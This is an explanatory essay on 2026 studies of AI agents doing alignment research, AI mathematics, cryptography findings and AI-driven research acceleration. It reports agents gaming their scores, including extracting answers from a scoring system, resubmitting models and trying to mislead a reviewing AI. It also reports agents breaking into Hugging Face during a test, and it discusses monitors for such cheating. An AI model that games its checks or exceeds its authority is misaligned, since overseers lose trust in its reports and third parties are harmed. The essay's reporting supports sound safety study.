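Wen and colleagues used two small open models, with half a billion and four billion parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000.

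Each agent proposed its own ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and posted its findings to a forum that the others could read. The researchers gave each one a vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered nearly three times as much as the people had. A fixed workflow also reduced their progress. Without one, they would test an idea with little compute before starting a full training run.

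One of their methods recovered 0.78 of the gap. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples and combines the teacher's labels with the larger student model's initial predictions. It then trains the student on the combined labels and repeats the process with the improved student's predictions.

The comparison with the human researchers makes the agents look better than it should. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and these two researchers were tuning known methods rather than looking for new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on the test.

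Results on other tasks are therefore better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports tests of the agents' two best methods on judging solutions to mathematical and coding problems. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance in coding.

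The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They tested only one method and suspect they set it up poorly, so the result is weak evidence about whether such methods can work at that scale. All of the study's large gains came from small models.

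Anthropic cautioned that the agents were not general-purpose alignment scientists, since the researchers had picked a problem with a single objective score. They also picked it because a general method for learning from a weak teacher might let people train agents on tasks that have no such score, with their own unreliable judgement as the teacher. The method would have to handle human errors, which may be quite unlike those of a very small language model.

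The study gives some support to Leike's premise that judging ideas is easier than having them. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to devise them. They expect understanding and checking such methods to become harder if developers train agents only to get results, and they suggest also training agents to produce work that people can follow.

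### Ten known faults in small models

Wen also worked on a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026. Its agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten known faults in open models with two to seven billion parameters.

| Fault | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user |
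| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request when someone disguises it |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or in a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
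| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each fault, the research went as follows:

1. Four "librarian" agents read the published literature and wrote up each relevant method as a recipe in a shared survey.
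2. Five research agents read the survey. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it could not change its explanation afterwards.
3. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the answers of a stronger model.
4. The research agent trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result to a leaderboard that all five agents could see. Each agent then tried something else, for up to 48 hours.

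The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method closed:

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 60%, 30% and 0% of the gaps would have an ordinary average of 30% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore had to make progress on every benchmark to get any credit.

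The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception but only 26% for sycophancy. For every fault, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains largely remained when the researchers applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, and the selected method lowered this only to 5.7. A method from the middle of the leaderboard did just as well, at 5.4. For prompt injection, the selected method lowered the score much further, from 8.7 to 2.1, but a method from the middle of the leaderboard had already reached 2.5. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for only these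 two faults, and in both, the agents' progress from the middle of the leaderboard to the top produced little or no extra safety in the audit.

When the researchers had agents work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap on the other by 12%. The results in the main study thus depended on people assembling a varied set of tests. For each benchmark they considered, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 of the model's responses to make sure it measured the right thing.

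People also had to anticipate side effects. In a separate experiment, twelve agents spent a week improving a model with 32 billion parameters on ten kinds of safety at once. Their highest-scoring attempt got 48 points but failed a check the researchers had set up to catch models that refuse harmless requests. The best attempt that passed every check got 22. Without the refusal check, the agents would have appeared to do twice as well by making the model less helpful.

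The checks on general ability were looser. In the main study, the methods selected for all ten faults lowered the model's instruction-following score, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Because the samples were small, a method could pass unless the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. The checks could therefore rule out a collapse in ability, but not a noticeable decline.

### Against 28 human researchers

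To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to work out a training method and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them on the same benchmarks.

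The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, while each agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Running all five agents for 6.4 hours would cost at most about $130, excluding the chips used for training.

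The contest favored the agents because they could see their scores and the human researchers could not. When a method failed on one benchmark, the agents could keep fixing it and trying again, as researchers normally do. The agents' winner was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, whereas people submitted only a handful of ideas for each fault. Scores vary by luck, so the best of 150 will tend to look better than it is. The paper does not treat the result as a direct comparison, and it notes that researchers at the leading companies might have had better ideas. A fairer test would let people revise their methods or enter only each agent's first attempt.

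The best human and AI ideas were sometimes similar. For deception, both started from the observation that a small model may answer a question correctly when asked plainly, then give a false answer under pressure. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would in a neutral setting. The human researcher concentrated the training on questions where the model had given in to pressure. The agent used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, to teach the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything.

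The researchers also tested whether human ideas made good starting points. They gave 30 groups of agents one human idea each to develop and let another 30 groups choose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. For jailbreaks, they also gave five agents five different human ideas. This made the agents' methods more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts, and the final results were no better.

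This seems to conflict with the April study, in which different starting directions helped a lot. One possible explanation is that the August agents already had a survey of the literature and a leaderboard to guide them. They had also all read the same human research before they began, so the August result does not show that human ideas are useless to them. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of their methods built on an approach that human researchers had published in 2023. Without internet access, agents with a survey closed 29% of the gap on sycophancy and agents without one closed 21%, though each figure comes from a single run. For these ten faults, a researcher's extra suggestion may have added little to the existing literature. The result may not carry over to an alignment problem with no literature.

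### A weaker Claude works on a stronger one

In most of these experiments, a powerful model improved a much weaker one. Plans to have each AI help align the next, such as Christiano's ALBA and Leike's alignment MVP, require a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Chen and colleagues tested this on a small scale by having Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The early version had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release.

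Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best raised Opus 4.8's alignment score on a Petri audit to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. Sonnet 5 got this close with around 2,400 examples, while published training programmes for open models have used hundreds of thousands or more.

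Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the proposal that AI could align its successors. But the gap in capability was tiny, at 156 against 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Sonnet 5 also optimised directly for the audit that produced the final score, whereas Anthropic's full training has to prepare the model for many situations the audit does not cover. The result shows that a slightly weaker AI can cheaply reduce known faults in a stronger one, but it does not show, and the authors do not claim, that the two versions of Opus 4.8 would be almost equally safe in use.

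### Choosing between research proposals

The agents in these studies could succeed despite having many bad ideas, because they learned within hours which ones worked. Much alignment research offers no such feedback, so researchers have to judge which projects are worth doing before they start. In August 2026, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested how well AI models could make that judgment.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. An AI model had to say which of the two that researcher preferred.

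The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Another experienced researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. This estimate is based on 85 of the pairs and uses scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person whose preference was being matched. Often nobody else had scored both proposals, so one person's score for one proposal was compared with another person's score for the other. According to the paper, this probably makes the estimate slightly too low.

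With 92 pairs, a model that guessed every time would score between about 40% and 60% in nineteen tests out of twenty. Fable 5's score is at the very edge of this range, and the other 18 models' scores are inside it. If all 19 had guessed independently, the chance of at least one doing as well as Fable 5 would have been roughly 40% to 50%. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and rose by the same amount when it scored the proposals one at a time. But these tests used the same small set of proposals.

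The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is harder to attribute to luck. If the pairs were independent, the 95% margin of error would put the 17-point difference between about 4 and 30 points. The true uncertainty is larger because the 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs. The test gives fairly good evidence that the models were worse than the researchers at predicting other researchers' preferences, but it cannot reliably rank the models or detect a modest improvement from one to the next. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many pairs.

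The human judgements were unreliable. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The 77% figure applies to the pairs on which somebody had a strong and clear preference. Baig and colleagues found that 17% of the disagreements came from one researcher misreading the proposal, 23% from different expectations about things like how future AI would behave, and 21% from different views on what makes a project valuable. Nobody carried out the proposed projects to see who was right, so a model could do badly on this test and still choose good research, or match the experts and share their mistakes.

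Readers of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a proper chance to judge the proposals. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each one, including discussion, and the models could not search the web or talk to one another. Better conditions might help both. However, the models had specific weaknesses. Changing the order of two proposals could shift a model's estimate of which was better by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they and the human researchers had been told not to focus on this.

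Poor judgement of this kind matters less when experiments are quick and inexpensive. Anthropic suggested after the April study that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, and the August agents' 150 attempts per fault are consistent with this. Trying many ideas helps much less when a project takes months or when nobody knows how to score its result.

### Deciding what to measure

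In both of Anthropic's studies, people chose the problem and the measure of success. Wen and colleagues expected designing good evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research once agents could propose and test ideas. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026), Li, Jin and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, tested whether agents could take over that work too.

Researchers asked an agent running on Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 to design a benchmark that would be hard for AI research agents. It wrote ten tasks, then revised them up to ten times based on other agents' attempts and criticism from AI judges. A good benchmark had to pass the judges' checks and produce low scores, because one that every model can already pass reveals little.

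The researchers varied how much direction a person gave the agent at the start. The agent picked its own subject when it was given no direction, but with some direction it built a benchmark that tests how well models judge whether an author's reply to a peer reviewer answers the reviewer's objection. Alignment research often needs this kind of judgement. The table shows how well two models did on the resulting benchmarks. A lower score counts in favour of the agent that designed the benchmark.

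| Human direction | Score of Muse Spark 1.1 | Score of Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 98 |
| One sentence on what to measure | 84 | 83 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 44 | 66 |

A sentence of advice helped only a little with Muse Spark, while detailed direction halved its score. A person could also help an agent that was stuck. The researchers let an agent work for five rounds on a benchmark of hidden bugs in training code, then continued the project with two copies of the agent. A person told one copy to use longer jobs, complete code files and more realistic tests, while the other continued alone. Muse Spark's score fell to 64 on the first copy's benchmark, compared with 88 on the second's.

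The agent's unaided attempts had flaws that could not be seen from a score alone. In one case, it left the answers in files that the agents being tested could read, which made the tasks look easy. AI judges caught this and several other flaws, so people may not have to do all of the checking.

The evidence for human direction is limited because the comparison relies on one unaided run and each benchmark had only ten tasks. The detailed instructions also came with source material that a person had selected, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Li and colleagues expect agents to need less help as models improve. Still, the effect was large, whereas the August experiment found that human ideas made no difference. The August agents had a fixed target and could discover what worked, while Meta's agent had to decide what was worth measuring.

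### Finding the cheats

Agents that work towards a score sometimes find ways to get it without doing the research. In the April study, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematical problem was usually correct, and ignored the teacher. On coding tasks, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the results, but when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

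The August study had stricter rules, and the agents' records were searched for cheating afterwards. The search flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposal. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one flagged attempt reached the top three for its fault, and none became a method reported in the study.

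These are only the cases that the monitors caught, so the true number could be higher. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that ran the research agents, confirmed each one. Li and colleagues provide some evidence on how well such monitors work. Their HackBench consists of 169 records of AI research projects that contain cheating. In 41 the agent cheated of its own accord, and in the rest the researchers had an AI insert the cheating into an honest record. The monitor has to identify the cheating commands, usually just one in a record that typically has 264 commands and more than a million characters.

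The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the cheating commands on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were cheating. Its F1 score, which is high only when both rates are high, was 65 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.8 found 55% of the cheating commands and had an F1 of 52. The weakest of the eight models had an F1 of 32.

These figures do not carry over directly to the August study. Its monitor had to recognise that an attempt involved cheating, which is easier than naming the exact command, and it could read the agent's reasoning in sections. If it still missed cheats at Opus 4.8's HackBench rate, the true share would be about 4.4% instead of 2.4%. HackBench also contains no honest records, so it does not measure a monitor's false alarm rate.

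An occasional lucky score does little harm if people retest the winning method, as they did in the August study. Deliberate concealment is more serious. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on its score might tamper with the scoring or choose which runs to report. A scheming agent would have even more reason to hide its actions. The low rate of cheating in this study doesn't show how often people would catch such an agent.

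### Problems without a score

On problems that people have already defined and can measure, AI agents can now find useful training methods faster and more cheaply than human researchers. The speed comes largely from short experiments. With 30 minutes of training each, 150 attempts take 75 hours on a single chip. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults may appear only when an AI has worked independently for days. If each attempt took a day to test, five agents in parallel would need a month for the same search. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research would then fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get, and they propose training models to predict which experiments will succeed so that agents can skip the others.

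Agents also have no score to improve when a fault has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it was too rare in earlier models to measure. The paper suggests training an AI to forecast the next generation's faults from those of earlier models. Such a forecast would be most reliable if the next generation resembled the last. Yudkowsky worries that the most dangerous faults will first appear in systems that differ from their predecessors in important ways.

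No experiment so far has tested AI on the full alignment problem. None involved a model far more capable than people, or one known to be scheming, and none asked an agent to show that a method would still work on such a model. Weak-to-strong supervision is meant to stand in for this case, but the researchers needed the correct answers to calculate how much of the performance gap the agents had recovered, and people supervising a superintelligence would not have those answers.

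## 2026: Did research ability arrive apart from dangerous ability?

AI systems have solved very hard problems outside alignment, and how they did it is evidence about whether research ability can arrive apart from dangerous ability. In 2021, Ngo expected AI to become far better than humans at research while it was still much less able to seize power. Yudkowsky expected the two abilities to arrive close together, though he made a partial exception for mathematics, where AI has since had its most striking successes.

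### The proofs of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Two more results followed that month, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. One was a proof, in every dimension, of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves behave. The other was a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. Hundreds of papers had relied on this widely believed assumption that computers cannot solve certain problems quickly.

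On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

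In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky both thought such results were possible. Others were more surprised. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* records that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters expected one around 2035, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. Because Ngo and Yudkowsky both allowed for such a result, it does little to show which of them was right.

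The division of work between Alpöge and Claude is more informative. Alpöge chose to imitate an argument that settles a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting. That argument depends on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function is zero at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. He and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of transformations called theta lifts. For a sum of X terms, Claude proposed a chain √X steps long, which Alpöge thought would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". By his account, Claude far outpaced him near the end. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude also went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

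This looks much like what Ngo had hoped for. A person chose the direction, and the AI contributed ideas the person could not have supplied. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a very different outcome, in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware.

The proof is weaker evidence on whether mathematics needs deep thought. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many ideas that people had already toyed with but not managed to combine. That would fit the AI mathematician Yudkowsky imagined in 2021, which makes up for shallow understanding with a vast memory. At first glance, Keating thought the November proof looked completely different. But James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician, noted that no human fully understands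 it yet, so nobody can say how much of it is new.

People can trust the proof anyway, because software confirmed that it proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis. Alignment researchers have no agreed formal statement of what they want to prove, so they could not rely on software to check 17 million lines from an AI in the same way.

### One model for many kinds of work

In their first session, Ngo and Yudkowsky both pictured a more specialised AI mathematician than the one that arrived. Ngo imagined an AI that understood mathematics more deeply than humans do, but perhaps nothing else except some other sciences.

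OpenAI says its May proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model. In its account of a later set of proofs, it describes the model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 the same way. The evidence about the autumn results is less direct. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, which belongs to a family of general assistants. OpenAI compared the computing power used for an average October result to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a general-use product. A general-purpose model may still have had a lot of extra training in mathematics. Even so, companies evidently did not have to confine an AI to mathematics to make it very good at mathematics, and they had commercial reasons not to.

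Yudkowsky also made a more specific guess in 2021 that has held up well. Some of DeepMind's game-playing programs could be run at a greater search depth, but GPT-3 could not, and he expected dangerous AI to have a setting like this that people could turn up. The leading models now have something similar, since users can let them reason for longer or run many copies together. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) gives an example from before the November proof. Anthropic employees asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and encouraged it when its first attempt failed. Claude then improved a bound related to the hypothesis, using about 60 subagents and 31 million tokens of output over a day and a half. The example confirms that more computing power produces better mathematics, but it doesn't show that adding still more would make the model dangerous.

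Ngo drew evidence from GPT-3, which had learned to do some reasoning just by predicting text. He said he would be "significantly less optimistic" in a world where models could learn to reason only after training on tasks in complex environments, with rewards for success. That is not strictly what happened, because today's models still begin with text. But developers then reward them for solving problems, writing programs and completing tasks on a computer, and the research results of 2026 came after this further training. The evidence from GPT-3 therefore applies less well to the systems that now do research.

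In the September write-up that he later discussed with Yudkowsky, Ngo distinguished two kinds of reward-based training. One rewards an AI for doing well on bounded tasks, and the other for achieving long-term goals in rich environments. Most of his estimated risk of catastrophe came from the second kind, which he thought was a long way off because real-world feedback arrives so slowly. Yudkowsky did not expect suitable environments to be hard to build. Current training lies somewhere between the two, because a task that takes days is bounded but still requires an AI to plan, remember and recover from setbacks.

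### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the closest thing so far to a test of Yudkowsky's analogy of the red and blue cars. Breaking a cipher is largely a mathematical problem, and being able to do it is dangerous.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a version of the AES encryption standard with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected any system in use. The model had already found and exploited software vulnerabilities on its own.

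More seriously, OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards. They are withholding their methods and have tightened security around their most capable models. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend this research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

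These findings support Yudkowsky's view that research ability and dangerous ability are closely linked. He had considered theorem-proving unusually safe, but within weeks of the Riemann proof, the companies were disclosing that their models could help undermine security that people rely on every day. An AI with that ability would be worth stealing, whatever its goals.

The findings are much weaker evidence about the models' motives. Researchers were deliberately testing what the models could do, and people then decided whom to tell. Ngo's hope rested largely on AI having less agency than humans, and a model can find a flaw in a cipher without any large-scale or long-term aims. The cryptographic results are consistent with AI being dangerous mainly when people misuse it, which is a serious problem but not the one Yudkowsky was describing.

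### Agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and found in August that hundreds of agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the models hacked the company inadvertently and that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot". California, which sued the company in November, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

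The incident also fits more than one side of the 2021 debate. If METR is right about the motive, the agents were trying to find out how they were being graded, not to gain lasting power. Ngo thought training on bounded tasks would produce narrow aims of this sort. But the agents broke into another company to pursue this one, which is a small example of the danger Yudkowsky saw in effective search rather than in any inner drive.

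OpenAI was deliberately drawing out the agents' hacking ability in a test, so the incident doesn't cleanly show whether research ability brings hacking ability with it. The agents did not have permission to use that ability on a real company, as they did.

### How long an AI can keep to a task

A July 2026 preprint comes close to testing Ngo's idea that a capable AI researcher might lose track of what it is doing after a week or a month. According to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, researchers gave leading AI agents questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to investigate them. The agents had to review the literature, run the experiments and write papers. The original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

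The preprint lists five recurring failures. One is "instruction drift", which resembles the loss of coherence that Ngo described. The others are poor judgement of what is worth publishing, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, trouble backing out of dead ends, and poor awareness of resources. Most of these are failures of judgement that an agent with a perfect memory could still have made. Two papers are a very small sample, and the people who scored them had written the human versions.

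Other agents have worked for longer than Ngo's example suggests. Anthropic's agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision for five days, and METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete is growing quickly. Agents often do this by storing information externally, as Anthropic's did on their shared forum. In the attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, 31 million tokens divided equally among 60 subagents would come to only about half a million each, so no single agent needed to keep track of the whole project.

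Yudkowsky had warned that traces of past events in an AI's data could defeat a limit on its memory. Developers deliberately provide such traces, in the form of notes and forums, because they make the agents more useful. So even where an AI has a short memory, this has turned out to be a weak safeguard.

### The forecasts so far

Yudkowsky guessed that AGI would stay near human level for less than five years, but scoring that guess requires agreement on when the period began. If it began with the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which many would consider far too early, the five years end in March 2028. If it began in 2026, they end in 2031. The forecast has not yet failed on any reasonable start date, and it could have come true already only if somebody has an AI that could destroy the world.

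The table sets the forecasts from the debate against events up to early December 2026.

| Forecast | Who made it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be far better than humans at proving theorems before it is a dangerous AGI | Ngo | AI has solved many problems that defeated humans; people still dispute how dangerous it is |
| AI may prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends | Yudkowsky | Correct |
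| AI will not design nanomachinery before the world ends | Yudkowsky | Open |
| AI without much general intelligence will do better science than a person at the 10th percentile | Ngo; Yudkowsky thought probably not | Hard to score, because the best research systems are fairly general |
| GPT-4 will not write correct scientific papers, and a GPT-5 of the same design probably will not | Yudkowsky | Right about GPT-4; the actual GPT-5 had extra training in reasoning, so it is not a fair test |
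| The dangerous kind of AI will have a dial that people can turn up | Yudkowsky | Leading models have one; the danger is still in dispute |
| A capable researcher might lose coherence after a week or a month | Ngo, as a possibility | Partly borne out, but shared notes help agents to continue |
| AGI will stay near human level for less than five years | Yudkowsky | Open until at least 2028 |

Yudkowsky better predicted what kind of AI would do the work. AI has done a great deal of useful research while people remained in charge, but this supports Ngo only to the extent that Yudkowsky's view made it unlikely. Yudkowsky said in the first session that an AGI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. AI has arguably passed Einstein's level in mathematics without disaster,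 which is some evidence for Ngo. But the six-day experiment shows that today's models fall well short of that level elsewhere.

### Yudkowsky's reaction to the Riemann proof

Yudkowsky saw the proof as a warning. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That uranium could not yet be used in a weapon, but the same process might soon produce uranium that could.

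His alarm in 2026 is compatible with his relaxed attitude in 2021, because it is about the methods behind the proof. He expects them to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. The shallow, specialised prover he had imagined in 2021 would have given him less reason to expect that. He had also prepared himself for the news. In December 2024 he told people to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, and to feel that way already, since they would predictably hear that news later if they lived.

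Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* takes his warning seriously but also considers that the kind of intelligence that proved the hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI might then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

This second possibility has a drawback for alignment research. Suppose AI becomes extremely good at whatever people can test and improves much more slowly at everything else. It would improve quickly at cryptographic attacks, since an attack either works or it doesn't, and at much of capability research. In alignment research, it would improve quickly at reducing measurable faults, like those Anthropic's agents reduced, but slowly at much of the judgement needed for an overall safety assessment. The weak results on *TASTE*, the test of research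 judgement, fit this pattern. Research ability and dangerous ability would then have separated to some extent, as Ngo hoped, but some of the most dangerous skills would be ahead of some of the most needed ones.

### An experiment nobody has reason to run

Companies train the same models on mathematics, programming, computer security and much else. A model may be good at several of these because they all draw on the same deep patterns, as Yudkowsky believes, or because the company trained it on each one.

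To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to train an AI to the level of the best mathematicians without rewarding it for programming, using computers or pursuing goals over long periods. They could then measure how easily it learned to hack, deceive or make long-term plans. Ngo considered a similar case in 2021 and predicted that an AI trained to human level only at answering questions would find many real-world tasks about as hard as chimpanzees find science. The experiment would cost a company a great deal and leave it with a less useful product.

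The result would matter less to Yudkowsky than to Ngo, because Yudkowsky's claim was about what developers would build first. Developers have preferred general models, so he was right on this point, even if a safer specialized model turns out to be possible.

His larger claim was about an AI that could solve the full alignment problem, and no AI has yet shown that it can. He never said that every weaker system would escape human control, so the fact that people still direct their research systems doesn't refute him. The break-in at Hugging Face and the cryptographic discoveries don't prove him right either, because a system can be dangerous in those ways and still be far from able to take over. The models that proved the major theorems of 2026 had a precise statement to prove and a machine to check each step. An AI that aligned a superintelligence would probably have to do much of the work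 without either, and nobody yet knows what other abilities it would need.

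## Autumn 2026: How AI companies divide AI labour between capabilities and alignment

A company could assign its best model to alignment research and keep it off capability research, even if nobody can build an AI that is good at alignment research but lacks dangerous abilities. By autumn 2026, the leading companies were measuring how much AI sped up their own research, and Anthropic had begun to restrict what its newest models could work on.

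### How fast capabilities are improving

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models had since reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

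Models did much worse when METR tested their judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both weaknesses matter because alignment research depends on well-designed evaluations and on arguments that nobody can yet test.

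Anthropic gave METR 11 weeks of access to its internal data and staff so METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's best guess was that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be improving its models only 1.2 times as fast as a year earlier without the extra help from AI.

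One main piece of evidence is Anthropic's test scores for every model it has built, including three unreleased ones that are better than any public model. From around October 2025, the scores rise about twice as fast as before. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. It thought new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it had lasted.

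The estimate is hard for outsiders to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

The report still changed many people's forecasts. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an update whose main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. Everyone who wrote it now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development a lot. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes the update as a response to METR's report, so the two should not count as independent evidence. He puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at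 somewhat under 50%.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

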